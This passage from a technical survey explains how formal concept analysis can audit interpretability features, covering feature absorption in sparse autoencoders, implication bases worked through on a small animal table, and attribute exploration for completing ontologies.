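Starting from the units gave better results. Some units fired mostly on tokens where a second unit also fired. When the second unit fired on less than 1% of all tokens, the first unit's concept was a kind of the second's in 70% of the 40 pairs tested. For example, units for Reuters and CNN were included in a unit for news media. However, 87% of the units included in another were included in a much broader one. When the broader unit fired on more than 10% of tokens, the relation held in only 3% of pairs, so most inclusions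 between units are poor evidence that one concept is a kind of another.

### Concepts that only a combination of units picks out

Even if two units each fire on many things, the tokens on which both fire may still have something in common. The researchers took 120 pairs of units that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. They showed a language model some tokens from each overlap and some from outside it, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words to tell them apart. They then used a separate query to apply the rule to new tokens. The rule identified the overlap with an F1 above 0.7 in 37 of the 120 pairs, although almost none of the overlaps matched any single unit.

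In 14 of these 37 pairs, the overlap was an obvious combination. In one pair, one unit fired on ancient names such as Hadrian and Pompeii, the other fired on words for outdated things such as "archaic" and "vintage", and both fired on words about ancient times. In seven pairs, the language model identified nothing in common between the units, yet their overlap was clear. In one of these, one unit fired on forms of "add" and the other on verbs for sorting and arranging. Together they picked out verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete", with an F1 of 0.94.

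However, rules for tokens on which one unit fired without the other did no better than chance on new tokens. This fits how closure works, since combining closed sets with "and" always gives a closed set, but combining them with "not" might not. The language model also could not describe any pattern in six of the 120 overlaps, even though one of those pairs fired together 18 times as often as chance.

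These overlaps offer a practical way to name unnamed nodes, like the aquatic egg-layers in the animal table. A researcher can list the overlaps, describe them and add the good ones to the vocabulary. But the descriptions need testing on new tokens, because the language model's own judgment was useless as a filter. It rated 38% of the well-described overlaps as capturing what their two units shared, and 37% of the others.

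### Feature absorption

Suppose an autoencoder has one unit for tokens that start with "s" and another for tokens that start with "st". Both should fire on "stasis". But training favors few active units, and every "st" token is also an "s" token. The autoencoder can therefore add the "s" direction to the "st" unit's direction and leave the "s" unit off, which gives an equally good reconstruction with one fewer active unit. This is called feature absorption, and it makes the general unit unreliable because that unit doesn't fire on the cases that have a more specific unit.

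Absorption breaks the implication from a specific concept to a more general one. A unit named "starts with s" should fire on every token that starts with "st", because those tokens also start with "s". If it doesn't, its name is wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest checking each unit with a general name against the more specific concepts it should cover.

They measured this in Top-K autoencoders with about 65,000 units, using the units whose directions best matched each letter's probe:

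| Active units per token | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter's tokens on which only a more specific unit fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Chance that the letter's unit fires when a more specific one does | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Number of letters for which the same unit fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Letters that are label-closed | 23% | 96% | 27% |

Allowing more active units almost eliminates absorption, but with 640 active, the unit for one letter also fires on most tokens of about eight other letters. A low absorption rate can therefore mean that the units have become too broad to be useful. A label-closed share is also weak evidence about an autoencoder's design unless the number of active units is known.

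In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues studied absorption with the same first-letter task and described it as a specific unit taking over from a general one. Zhang and colleagues interpret the two units differently. In one autoencoder, the s unit missed 682 test tokens that start with s, and a single other unit absorbed 306 of them. That other unit fired on tokens with "st" anywhere, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with s. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat "s near the start" and "st anywhere" as two overlapping concepts, neither of which contains the other.

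The paper reports 7,067 absorbing units, none of which lay inside the letter's own unit. It treats this as evidence against the older account, but the evidence is weak. If a specific unit takes over completely, the general unit never fires alongside it, so their sets of tokens do not overlap and neither could lie inside the other. The better evidence is that about half of the absorbing units' tokens did not start with the letter. Many of these units stood for a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and the German "zuhause", which does not start with h.

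The two accounts are compatible about the cause, because a limit on active units can keep a general unit from firing whether the more specific concept lies inside the general one or only overlaps it. In Top-K autoencoders with 20 active units, the letter's unit had a positive score on 85–96% of the tokens where only a more specific unit fired, but other units outranked it. With 80 or more active units, the letter's unit typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th, far below the cutoff.

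Absorption accounts for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's node missed. The node for b missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber", and other units had absorbed almost none of these. The language model encodes their first letter only weakly, so no change to the autoencoder is likely to recover them.

### Can an autoencoder learn a hierarchy?

Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder can prevent the broken implication. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave each general unit its own small autoencoder, which runs only when the general unit fires, so a specific unit can't be active without its general one. They trained this design on a billion activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, and it reconstructed them better than a standard autoencoder and showed less absorption on the first-letter task. One general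 unit for marriage had specific units for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from the same design on image models. The implication held, as the design guarantees, but the supposedly specific units were often more general than the ones above them, or had no clear meaning. The two studies used different kinds of data and different tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. However, most of Muchane and colleagues' evidence that the hierarchy is meaningful consists of examples, while Grandien and colleagues scored whole hierarchies. Forcing one unit to fire with another evidently does not ensure that their concepts are related.

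Grandien and colleagues compared six types of autoencoder. For most types, they built a hierarchy from 500,000 images by placing one unit above another if it usually fired when the other did, then tested the hierarchy on another 500,000 images. A standard Top-K autoencoder gave a sensible hierarchy of about 2,100 units, but nearly all of it had only two levels. A version trained with several nested limits on the number of active units gave a deeper hierarchy, with 1,147 units at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 for the standard version. Some of its groups were odd, such as a unit for "pool" with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards below it, probably because the image model had learned from captions.

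They also found a milder form of absorption, in which both units fire but the general one fires more weakly as the specific one fires more strongly. A yes-or-no table can't show this because it marks both units as firing.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, general concepts that disappear as an autoencoder grows should return when it grows further. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on two models that turn texts into vectors, and looked for three hierarchies: letter prefixes, places and species. At every level of all three, the average match between concepts and units was best at one of the two largest sizes. The match for texts beginning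 with "a" got worse at medium sizes and then recovered, as predicted.

That dip vanished when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active units as the largest ones. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that absorption rates fell sharply when more units were active. Peng and colleagues' more positive result about hierarchies is partly due to an easier test. They matched each concept separately to its best unit and chose the best activation threshold for it, while Zhang and colleagues counted any positive activation and required the smaller concept's node to lie inside the larger one's. An autoencoder could have good units for both "a" and "ap" and still fail Zhang and colleagues' test.

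### Small changes in meaning

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether the units that fire on a noun also fire when adjectives are added, as they should, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and recorded the units active at the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel." Typically 20–60% of the units that fired on the bare noun stopped firing in the longer phrase, and the share rose with each adjective.

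Top-K autoencoders have to lose some units, because a new one can become active only if another drops out. But the effect also appeared in autoencoders without a fixed limit on active units, and in language models of widely different sizes. Absorption could explain part of the loss, if "yellow shovel" had a unit of its own. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of it, because autoencoders designed to reduce absorption lost units in much the same way.

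Some of the loss may come from the language model rather than a fault in the autoencoder. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost units had been active at an earlier layer, usually at the noun itself. The model may have already used that information and stopped representing it. In most of these cases, the unit's input at the noun had faded to nearly zero rather than becoming strongly negative.

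The active units also failed to reflect how typical people consider each member of a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the overlap between the units active for "bird" and those active for each species had almost no correlation with such ratings. Using the overlaps to sort words into categories worked no better than using the model's raw activations.

The lost units matter more for closure tests than the typicality ratings do. If the instances of "shovel" include "yellow shovel" and "old yellow shovel", fewer units fire on all or most of them than on the bare noun, so fewer are left to exclude everything that isn't a shovel. A concept could therefore pass a closure test on a list of single words, like the tokens in the first-letter experiment, but fail on ordinary sentences.

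## Implication bases: the shortest list of rules that a table obeys

Feature absorption breaks the expected rule that a token starting with "st" also starts with "s". A researcher can test such a rule directly only after thinking of it, but an implication basis also covers rules that nobody thought of. It is a list of implications from which every other implication that holds in the table follows, and none of the rules in the list follows from the rest.

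### When a rule holds and when it follows

An implication A → B holds in a table unless some row has all of A but not all of B. It therefore holds if no row has all of A. For example, no animal in the animal table has both feathers and fur, so "whatever has feathers and fur can fly" holds there.

Five columns allow 32 premises and 32 conclusions, which makes 1,024 possible implications. In the animal table, 501 of them hold. Of these, 243 are trivial because the conclusion is part of the premise, as in "whatever flies and lays eggs can fly". Five rules are enough to derive the other 258.

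One can check whether an implication follows from a list of rules by starting with its premise and repeatedly adding the conclusion of any rule whose premise is already in the set, until nothing changes. The implication follows if the final set contains its conclusion. For example, "whatever flies and is aquatic lays eggs" follows from "whatever flies and is aquatic has feathers" and "whatever has feathers lays eggs". Kuznetsov (2004), in *On the Intractability of Computing the Duquenne-Guigues Base*, breaks such derivations into three steps, known as Armstrong rules. They add columns to a premise, merge the conclusions of two rules with the same premise, or chain two rules when the first one's conclusion is the second one's premise.

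Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2017), in *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases*, define the properties that a list of rules should have:

- It is sound if every rule in it holds in the table.
- It is complete if every implication that holds in the table follows from it.
- It is non-redundant if no rule in it follows from the others.

An empty list is sound but usually incomplete, while the list of all 501 implications is sound and complete but highly redundant. A non-redundant list may still be longer than necessary. For example, A → B and A → C may both be needed, but the single rule A → B, C can replace them. According to *The joy of implications, aka pure Horn functions* (2014), a non-redundant basis has the fewest rules possible if each rule's conclusion is the full closure of its premise.

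Completeness here concerns only the table. A list of rules can be complete even if the vocabulary lacks a concept that the network needs.

### The Duquenne–Guigues basis of the animal table

Guigues and Duquenne (1986), in *Familles minimales d'implications informatives résultant d'un tableau de données binaires*, introduced a basis with the fewest possible rules. Its premises are known as pseudo-intents. A set of columns P is a pseudo-intent if it meets two conditions:

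- P is not closed.
- If P contains a smaller pseudo-intent, it also contains that pseudo-intent's closure.

The basis has one rule, P → P″, for each pseudo-intent P. Rudolph (2026), in *Pseudo-Closed Family Verification is NP-Complete*, remarks that students and even some researchers find this definition hard because it seems circular. But whether P is a pseudo-intent depends only on smaller sets, so one can start with the smallest sets and work upward. In the animal table, this goes as follows:

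1. The empty set is closed, and so is every single column except feathers, whose closure adds eggs. {feathers} is therefore a pseudo-intent.
2. Four of the ten pairs are closed. Three others contain feathers without eggs, so they fail the second condition. The remaining three are pseudo-intents: {flies, eggs}, {flies, aquatic} and {fur, eggs}.
3. Every set of three columns is either closed or lacks something that an earlier rule would add.
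4. Among the sets of four, only {feathers, fur, aquatic, eggs} qualifies. It contains everything the earlier rules require, but no animal has all four properties, so its closure is all five columns.

The table below gives the five rules, leaving out the part of each conclusion that repeats the premise.

| Rule | Animals with the premise | True outside the table? |
|---|---|---|
| feathers → eggs | eagle, duck, penguin | yes, all birds lay eggs |
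| flies, eggs → feathers | eagle, duck | no, butterflies have no feathers |
| flies, aquatic → feathers, eggs | duck | no, diving beetles have no feathers |
| fur, eggs → aquatic | platypus | no, echidnas live on land |
| feathers, fur, aquatic, eggs → flies | none | yes, no living animal has both feathers and fur |

Three of the five rules hold only because the table has so few animals. The last rule, which looks absurd, holds because feathers and fur never occur together. Its premise could be just "feathers, fur", since the first rule then adds eggs and the fourth adds aquatic. The Duquenne–Guigues basis has the fewest rules possible, but the rules may be longer than necessary.

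*Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) points out that a "direct" basis can be more efficient in practice. It can have more rules, but one pass through them finds any closure. For the six animals, the direct basis also has five rules, and its last rule, "feathers, fur → flies, aquatic", is easier to read.

The five rules are enough to rebuild the lattice, because a set of columns is closed exactly when it obeys all of them. The first rule excludes eight of the 32 possible sets, those that have feathers but not eggs. The remaining rules, in table order, exclude a further four, two, three and one. This leaves 14 sets, which are the intents of the 14 nodes.

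### Finding the basis by counting

Bernhard Ganter's NextClosure algorithm finds the basis without testing every set. Janostik, Konecny and Krajča (2020), in *LinCbO*, explain it as counting in binary. Write each set as a string of ones and zeros, in the column order feathers, fur, flies, aquatic, eggs, so that {eggs} is 00001 and {aquatic} is 00010. The algorithm goes through sets in numerical order, so it reaches any set only after dealing with all its subsets. It starts at the empty set with no rules and repeats these steps:

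1. Compare the current set with its closure in the table. If they are equal, the set is the intent of a node. If not, the set is a pseudo-intent, so add a rule from it to its closure.
2. To find the next set, go through the columns from right to left. If a column is in the set, remove it. If it isn't, add it and apply all the rules found so far.
3. If the rules added nothing to the left of the new column, the result is the next set. Otherwise, undo the addition and move on to the next column to the left.

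The first five sets, which are the empty set, {eggs}, {aquatic}, {aquatic, eggs} and {flies}, are all closed. The sixth, {flies, eggs}, is not closed, so it gives the first rule. After {flies, aquatic}, the algorithm tries to add eggs, but the first rule then adds feathers, the leftmost column, so the algorithm skips {flies, aquatic, eggs}. It stops at the set of all five columns, after visiting 19 of the 32 sets, of which 14 are intents and five are pseudo-intents.

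### What an auditor can look for

Some rules show that a concept is redundant. A rule with an empty premise lists concepts that apply to every row, such as "is an animal". If one rule leads from concept A to concept B and another leads from B to A, the two concepts have identical columns. For example, "has a beak or bill" applies to the same four animals as "eggs", so either could replace the other. But a butterfly lays eggs and has no beak, so the match may be due to the choice of rows.

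A concept can also duplicate a combination of others. If someone added "aquatic egg-layer" to the vocabulary, the basis would let us derive "aquatic" and "eggs" from it, and derive it from those two together. The new concept would name node 7 without creating a new node.

Other rules show which concepts never occur together. Feathers and fur never occur together in nature, but a rule like this could also result from a gap in the data. If "striped" and "aquatic" never occur together in a set of photographs, someone may have forgotten to include striped fish.

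A rule can contradict domain knowledge for different reasons, depending on where the table came from. If people annotated the animals, "fur, eggs → aquatic" suggests that the table lacks a counterexample, such as the echidna. If the crosses are a network's own predictions and the photographs do include echidnas, the network may be wrongly marking them as aquatic. An auditor can also check whether an expected rule is missing, as "st → s" would be after feature absorption. For rules that are harder to judge, the auditor can consult an expert through attribute exploration, or compare the basis for the predictions with the basis for the true labels to see where they differ.

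Implications can't express everything that is true of a table. Every animal in the table has either feathers or fur, but no set of implications can state this, because a conclusion lists columns that must all be present. Adding negated columns allows the rule "not feathers → fur", but makes the lattice much larger.

### How long a basis can get

A large lattice can have a short basis. Janostik and colleagues tested a table with 18 rows and 18 columns in which each row lacks a different column. Every set of columns is closed, so the lattice has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 nodes and the basis is empty. For a real table of 101 zoo animals and 28 columns, they found 379 nodes and 141 rules.

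Tables with few crosses can have more rules than nodes. A random table with 900 rows, 100 columns and four crosses per row had 2,472 nodes and 7,994 rules. In a table like this, about a third of the 4,950 pairs of columns never have crosses in the same row, and each of these pairs normally needs its own rule. Sparse autoencoders also produce tables with few crosses, because their units rarely fire. An autoencoder with 16,000 units has 128 million pairs of units, so its basis could easily be too long to read.

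The method of converting numbers into yes-or-no columns also matters. Janostik and colleagues converted a space shuttle data set with 43,500 rows in three ways, each time dividing the range of each numerical measurement into ten intervals. The running times are for their algorithm, LinCbO, a faster relative of NextClosure.

| Columns for each measurement | Total columns | Nodes | Rules | Running time |
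|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per interval | 97 | 2,931 | 810 | 0.4 seconds |
| Thresholds in one direction | 88 | 97,357 | 279 | 34 seconds |
| Thresholds in both directions | 178 | 38,199,148 | 936 | 4.4 hours |

The last basis is only slightly longer than the first but took over 37,000 times as long to find, mainly because the algorithm also has to visit every node. *Space efficient implementation of hypergraph dualization in the D-basis algorithm* (2025) describes the D-basis, which doesn't require building the lattice first. But as Borchmann and colleagues note, the D-basis is usually a longer list of rules.

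The shortest basis can be exponentially long in the size of the table. Kuznetsov proves this with a table of n pairs of columns and one target column. For each pair, one row has every column except that pair and the target. For each of the 2n paired columns, another row lacks only that column. Any row that has at least one column from each pair must also have the target, because every row without the target lacks a whole pair. A rule that infers the target from one chosen column per pair therefore holds, but it fails if we drop any of the chosen columns. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose the columns, and each gives a separate rule in the basis. With n = 30, the table has 90 rows and 61 columns, and its shortest basis has over a billion rules.

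Typical tables may not be this bad. *Average Size of Implicational Bases* (Kahn and Bazin, 2018) shows that in random tables where the number of rows grows no faster than some power of the number of columns, the average number of rules grows much more slowly than exponentially. But if most columns are rare, as they are for autoencoder units, the paper's upper limit on the average becomes exponential, though the actual basis could still be much shorter.

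A short basis can also be hard to find. Ignatov gives a polynomial limit on the time NextClosure needs between nodes when it lists only nodes. Distel and Sertkaya (2011), in *On the complexity of enumerating pseudo-intents*, proved that no algorithm can list pseudo-intents in a specified lexicographic order with a similar limit unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof left open whether another order would be easier.

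*Completeness of Canonical Closure Representations Is coNP-Complete* (Babin, 2026) settled the question with a proof found by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find every table's basis in time polynomial in the combined size of the table and the basis. The paper's main theorem also applies directly to auditing a list of rules. An auditor can check that the list is sound by comparing each rule with each row. But deciding whether a sound list is complete is coNP-complete, even if no rule has more than three columns in its premise. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has no solution.

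Shortening an existing list is much easier. Rudolph describes an algorithm that turns any list of rules into its Duquenne–Guigues basis, in time that grows with the square of the list's length. A researcher who already has a complete list, perhaps from an ontology, can therefore quickly reduce it to the smallest one.

### Wrong cells and lucky rules

A single wrong cell can invalidate a rule. If someone forgets the penguin's cross under "eggs", then "feathers → eggs" no longer holds, and only the weaker "feathers, flies → eggs" remains. The error also creates a false rule, "feathers, eggs → flies", which the penguin's correct row would violate. The basis grows from five rules to six, but the lattice still has 14 nodes, so counting nodes would not reveal the mistake.

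Well-supported rules are the most vulnerable to this kind of error. Suppose that concept B is always present when concept A is, but the detector for B misses 1% of cases at random. If A appears in ten rows, the rule "A implies B" has a 90% chance of holding in the table. With 100 rows, the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 rows it is 0.004%. Borchmann and colleagues therefore call it "futile" to compute exact bases for noisy data.

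Rules can also hold by luck. A vocabulary of 112 concepts allows 112 × 111 = 12,432 rules with one concept in the premise and one in the conclusion. Suppose each premise applies to ten rows, each conclusion applies to half of all rows, and the concepts are independent. Each rule then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding, so about 12 rules will hold by luck.

Longer premises make this problem much worse, because there are more of them and each applies to fewer rows. There are 683,760 possible rules with two concepts in the premise and one in the conclusion. If each pair of concepts occurred together in five rows, about 21,000 of these rules would hold by chance. Real concepts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that a long basis from a small table is likely to consist mostly of rules that hold by chance.

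### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to require minimum support, which means keeping only rules whose premise applies to at least a certain number of rows. *FCA Using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (Vargas-García and Wachtel, 2024) describes a program that prints this number beside each rule and uses red for rules that no row supports. In the paper's table of nine planets, including Pluto, only Uranus and Neptune support the rule that medium-sized planets are far from the sun and have a moon.

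The right minimum number of rows depends on how common a rule's conclusion is. With 112 concepts, if each conclusion applied to half of all rows, requiring 18 rows would reduce the expected number of one-to-one rules that hold by luck from 12 to 0.05. If each applied to 90% of rows, about 1,900 such rules would still be expected, and it would take 118 rows to get the number below 0.05.

Minimum support also removes true rules about rare cases, along with every rule about concepts that never occur together. In the animal table, a minimum of two rows keeps the false rule "flies, eggs → feathers" but removes the true rule about feathers and fur.

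A second remedy is to allow exceptions. *Implications partielles dans un contexte* (Luxenburger, 1991) studies partial implications. Each has a confidence, which is the share of rows with the premise that also have the conclusion. In the animal table, "Eggs → aquatic" has a confidence of 75%, because three of the four egg-layers are aquatic and the eagle is not. Allowing exceptions means we can keep a rule with 1,000 supporting rows despite a few wrong cells.

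When rules only have to reach a minimum confidence, they no longer chain reliably. For example, two of the three furry animals are aquatic, and two of the four aquatic animals have feathers, but no furry animal has feathers. *Relative Entailment Among Probabilistic Implications* (Atserias, Balcázar and Piceno, 2019) studies which of these rules still follow from others.

The Luxenburger basis avoids this problem by using only rules between neighboring nodes in the lattice. Confidences multiply along a chain of nested closed sets. For example, 3/4 of the egg-layers are aquatic and 2/3 of the aquatic egg-layers have feathers, so 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the egg-layers are both aquatic and feathered. But this basis requires the lattice and can be long. For the animal lattice, it has 19 rules, one for each pair of neighboring nodes that both contain at least one animal, while the exact basis has five.

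Allowing exceptions also lets more rules pass by chance. In the example with 112 concepts and ten rows per premise, allowing one exception per rule increases the expected number of these chance rules from 12 to about 134.

The third remedy is to accept a basis that is only approximately right. Borchmann and colleagues measure the error of a list of rules as the share of all possible sets of columns on which the list and the table disagree, meaning that a set is closed in the table but breaks a rule, or obeys every rule but isn't closed. A method gives a probably approximately correct basis if this error exceeds a chosen limit ε with a probability of less than δ. Their algorithm works by sampling:

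1. Start with no rules.
2. Draw random sets of columns, and check whether each is closed in the table and whether it obeys the current rules.
3. If a closed set breaks some rules, shorten their conclusions. If a set that isn't closed obeys every rule, tighten an existing rule or add a new one. Then start another round.
4. Stop when a round finds no disagreement. Round i consists of up to (i − log₂ δ)/ε draws, rounded up.

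With ε and δ both at 0.01, the first round takes at most 765 draws. The total time is polynomial in the number of columns, the size of the exact basis, 1/ε and 1/δ. This does not contradict Babin's result, because the algorithm is allowed to make mistakes.

At strict settings, the bases found were close to the exact ones. On 3,939 random ten-column tables with ε = 0.01, an average of 99.9% of the rules found were correct, and 99.9% of the rules in the exact basis followed from them. On a table of 13 airlines and the nine regions they fly to, ε = 0.1 gave a basis that differed from the exact one in a single rule.

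With ε = 0.5, however, one of the rules for the airlines was that no airline flies to both Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, although ten of the 13 do. The error of this basis was still only about 0.11, because most sets of columns are not closed, and a list of rules can be right about nearly all sets while being wrong about the few important ones that are closed.

This problem gets worse as the vocabulary grows. In the table of zoo animals, only 379 of the 268 million possible sets of columns are closed. The single rule "every animal has every property" is wrong about 378 of them, an error of about 0.0000014. A useless basis would therefore meet any realistic error limit. Borchmann and colleagues prove that their guarantee also holds if the sets come from another distribution, so a researcher could draw combinations of concepts that are likely to occur. The guarantee then covers only combinations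 as common as those in the sample.

Sampling can also extract rules from a model without a table. In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) turned combinations of properties into sentences and classified them using the responses of BERT-based language models. The resulting rules revealed gender biases about occupations. Blum and colleagues had to adapt the standard algorithm because a model's answers rarely fit a set of implications exactly. If two sets of properties obey a list of implications, so does their overlap, but a model can accept two sets and reject their overlap. The adapted algorithm looks for the strongest implications that the model's answers obey, and takes exponential time in the worst case.

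## Attribute exploration: finding missing examples in ontologies and language models

Three of the five rules in the animal table's basis are false, but they appear there because the table has no animal that breaks them. Attribute exploration is a way to find such animals. Bernhard Ganter developed it in the 1980s. It uses the same algorithm that computes the basis, but an expert judges each rule before it goes on the list.

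### The loop and its guarantee

The procedure starts with a table and a list of accepted rules, either of which may be empty. It goes through sets of columns in the same order as NextClosure:

1. Take the next set of columns that obeys all the accepted rules.
2. Compute its closure in the table. If the closure adds nothing, return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, ask the expert whether everything that has these columns, inside or outside the table, also has the ones that the closure adds.
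4. If the answer is yes, add the rule to the list and return to step 1. If the answer is no, add the expert's counterexample as a new row and return to step 2 with the same set, because the new row may refute only part of the conclusion.

The procedure stops when no sets are left. At that point, every valid implication follows from the accepted rules, and every invalid one has a counterexample in the table (*Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts*, 2021).

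*A General Form of Attribute Exploration* (Borchmann, 2018) gives the conditions for this guarantee. The set of columns must be finite and fixed from the start. Each counterexample must break the rule it is offered against and satisfy every rule that the expert confirms at any point. The initial rows and rules must also agree with the expert's views. Under these conditions, the procedure always stops, adds as few rules as possible, and never produces a question whose answer follows from earlier answers.

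These conditions require the expert to be consistent, but not to be right. Someone who had never heard of echidnas could consistently maintain that all furry egg-layers live in water. The final list would then completely describe that person's beliefs about the five columns, including the mistake. *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (2019) covers experts who recognize that they don't know some of the answers, in which case the result is only as complete as their knowledge allows.

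### Six questions about animals

Starting from the six animals and no accepted rules, an expert gets six questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Do all animals that fly and lay eggs have feathers? | No: the diving beetle (flies, aquatic, eggs) |
| 2. Do all aquatic animals that fly lay eggs? | Yes |
| 3. Are all furry animals that lay eggs aquatic? | No: the echidna (fur, eggs) |
| 4. Do all furry animals that fly and lay eggs have the other two properties as well? | Yes, because there are none |
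| 5. Do all animals with feathers lay eggs? | Yes |
| 6. Do all egg-laying animals with both feathers and fur have the other two properties as well? | Yes, because there are none |

The diving beetle refutes two rules from the old basis: the one in question 1, and the rule that aquatic animals that fly have feathers and lay eggs. Only the part of the second rule about eggs still holds, so question 2 leaves out feathers.

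The table now has eight rows and 17 nodes, and its basis consists of the four rules that the expert confirmed:

- feathers → eggs
- flies, aquatic → eggs
- feathers, fur, eggs → everything
- fur, flies, eggs → everything

The last rule also held in the original table, but there it followed from other rules, some of which were false. Now that the false rules are gone, it has to be listed separately.

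Questions 4 and 6 are awkward for a human expert, who could more easily say whether any animal has fur, flies and lays eggs. A program could word the question that way whenever no row in the table has all the attributes in the premise.

The answer to Question 2 depends on definitions. The pond olive, a European mayfly, grows up in water and flies as an adult, but the female keeps her eggs inside her until they are ready to hatch. Whether this breaks the rule depends on what "aquatic" and "eggs" mean. An expert who hasn't settled such cases beforehand may answer inconsistently.

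Attribute exploration can also require too many questions. If the initial list is empty, the expert has to confirm every rule in the final basis and supply the counterexamples. The basis for the zoo animals had 141 rules, so exploring a subject with a basis that long would take at least 141 answers.

The procedure finds missing rows, but only those that break a rule. It never prompts the expert to add the butterfly, because the eagle already shows that an animal that flies and lays eggs need not be aquatic, and the diving beetle shows that it need not have feathers. It also never prompts for the gull, which has the same row as the duck. If a network treats gulls and ducks differently, the vocabulary lacks a column to distinguish them. Exploration doesn't reveal this unless someone adds the gull and notices that its row is identical to the duck's when the two should differ.

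### When the expert is wrong

*Abstract Attribute Exploration with Partial Object Descriptions* (2015) defines the expert as the reliable source of information in an exploration. But real experts make mistakes, and it is harder to notice when they wrongly accept an implication than when they wrongly reject one.

Suppose the expert forgets about echidnas and says yes to question 3. Three more questions follow, slightly different from those in the table, and the expert can answer all of them correctly. The exploration then ends with five rules, one of them false, and the answers don't reveal the mistake. The procedure never rechecks an accepted rule, so only a later counterexample that violated the false rule would expose it.

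A wrong no is easier to detect than a wrong yes, because an expert who answers no has to name an animal as a counterexample and say which properties it has. Anyone can then check those properties. A yes may only mean that the expert failed to think of a counterexample. This difference matters even more when a language model takes the expert's place.

### Completing an ontology

An ontology formally describes a subject by defining classes, stating rules about how they relate, and usually listing some individuals that belong to them. Many ontologies are written in a description logic, a formal language that lets a program work out what follows from the definitions. In 2007, Franz Baader, Bernhard Ganter, Barış Sertkaya and Ulrike Sattler adapted attribute exploration to these ontologies, using a table with individuals as rows and classes as columns. Their method aims to check whether the ontology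 states all the rules that hold between chosen classes and lists enough individuals to refute all the rules that don't.

*A Survey on how Description Logic Ontologies Benefit from Formal Concept Analysis* (Sertkaya, 2011) explains that standard attribute exploration doesn't work on ontologies because it treats a blank table cell as a "no", while a statement missing from an ontology may be true or false. The adapted method therefore keeps two lists for each individual: the classes it is known to belong to and the classes it is known not to belong to. Membership in any other class is unknown. An individual refutes a rule only if the first list contains every class in the premise and the second contains at least one class in the conclusion.

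This makes counterexamples easier to give. To refute the first rule about animals, an expert only needs to say that diving beetles fly, lay eggs and have no feathers. But if the expert leaves "aquatic" unknown, the next question would be whether all aquatic animals that fly have feathers and lay eggs, and the expert would have to refute this separately. When the exploration ends, some facts about individuals may still be unknown, but every rule between the chosen classes is settled.

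Sertkaya's example starts with Syria, Turkey, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. The five classes are Asian countries, European countries, Mediterranean countries, EU members and members of the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia. The method produces eight questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Are all Mediterranean G8 members European and in the EU? | Yes |
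| Are all European G8 members in the EU? | No: Russia |
| Are all EU members European and in the G8? | No: Cyprus |
| Are all EU members in the G8 European? | Yes |
| Are all European EU members in the G8? | No: Spain |
| Are all Asian G8 members European? | No: Japan |
| Are all Asian EU members Mediterranean? | Yes |
| Are all Mediterranean EU members that are both Asian and European in the G8? | Yes |

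The ontology gains four rules and four countries. The last answer is yes only because no country in the example has all four properties. Cyprus counts as Asian but not European, while Turkey counts as both. If Cyprus also counted as both, it would refute the last rule, so whether the rule goes into the ontology depends on how Cyprus is classified.

### What experts found hard

Baader and colleagues' method was also tried with biologists, using an ontology of human protein phosphatases, a family of enzymes. Sertkaya notes that a biologist may have to read the literature, search protein databases or even run new experiments to answer a single question in such a field.

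The trial was promising but revealed two problems. The biologists sometimes gave wrong answers, and in the first version of the tool they had to start again to correct one. They also wanted to put off difficult questions and continue with others.

A later version, OntoComP, lets the expert pause, look through earlier answers, undo some of them and continue without answering the rest again. To postpone a question, the expert pauses the exploration, changes the order of the columns and restarts with the earlier answers in place. This often worked in practice, though the same question can still come up next. These changes help experts correct mistakes they notice, but they don't detect a wrong "yes" that nobody doubts.

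For some purposes, a program can replace the human expert. Baader had earlier used attribute exploration to work out which combinations of classes in an ontology imply others. In one example, neither having no sons nor having no daughters implies having no small children, but the two together do. A reasoning program can correctly determine whether such an implication holds because the answer depends only on the definitions, but it can't discover that the definitions leave out a fact about the world.

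Description logics raise another difficulty, because they can build new classes from old ones. The logic EL allows "and" and "related to some", as in "has a child who is a doctor". Such descriptions can nest without limit ("has a child who has a child who is a doctor"), so there are infinitely many possible columns. Sebastian Rudolph explored them in stages, stopping at a chosen depth of nesting. Baader and Felix Distel proved that even without a depth limit, the EL rules that hold in a finite set of data always have a finite basis. They later found an efficient way to compute it, and Distel adapted the method to accept counterexamples.

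### Audits without the full dialogue

Other projects use parts of formal concept analysis to check collections of knowledge without asking an expert about every rule. Hanika, Marx and Stumme (2019), in *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata*, computed implication bases from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. Wikidata then had more than 52 million items and 5,592 properties, far more than one person could survey.

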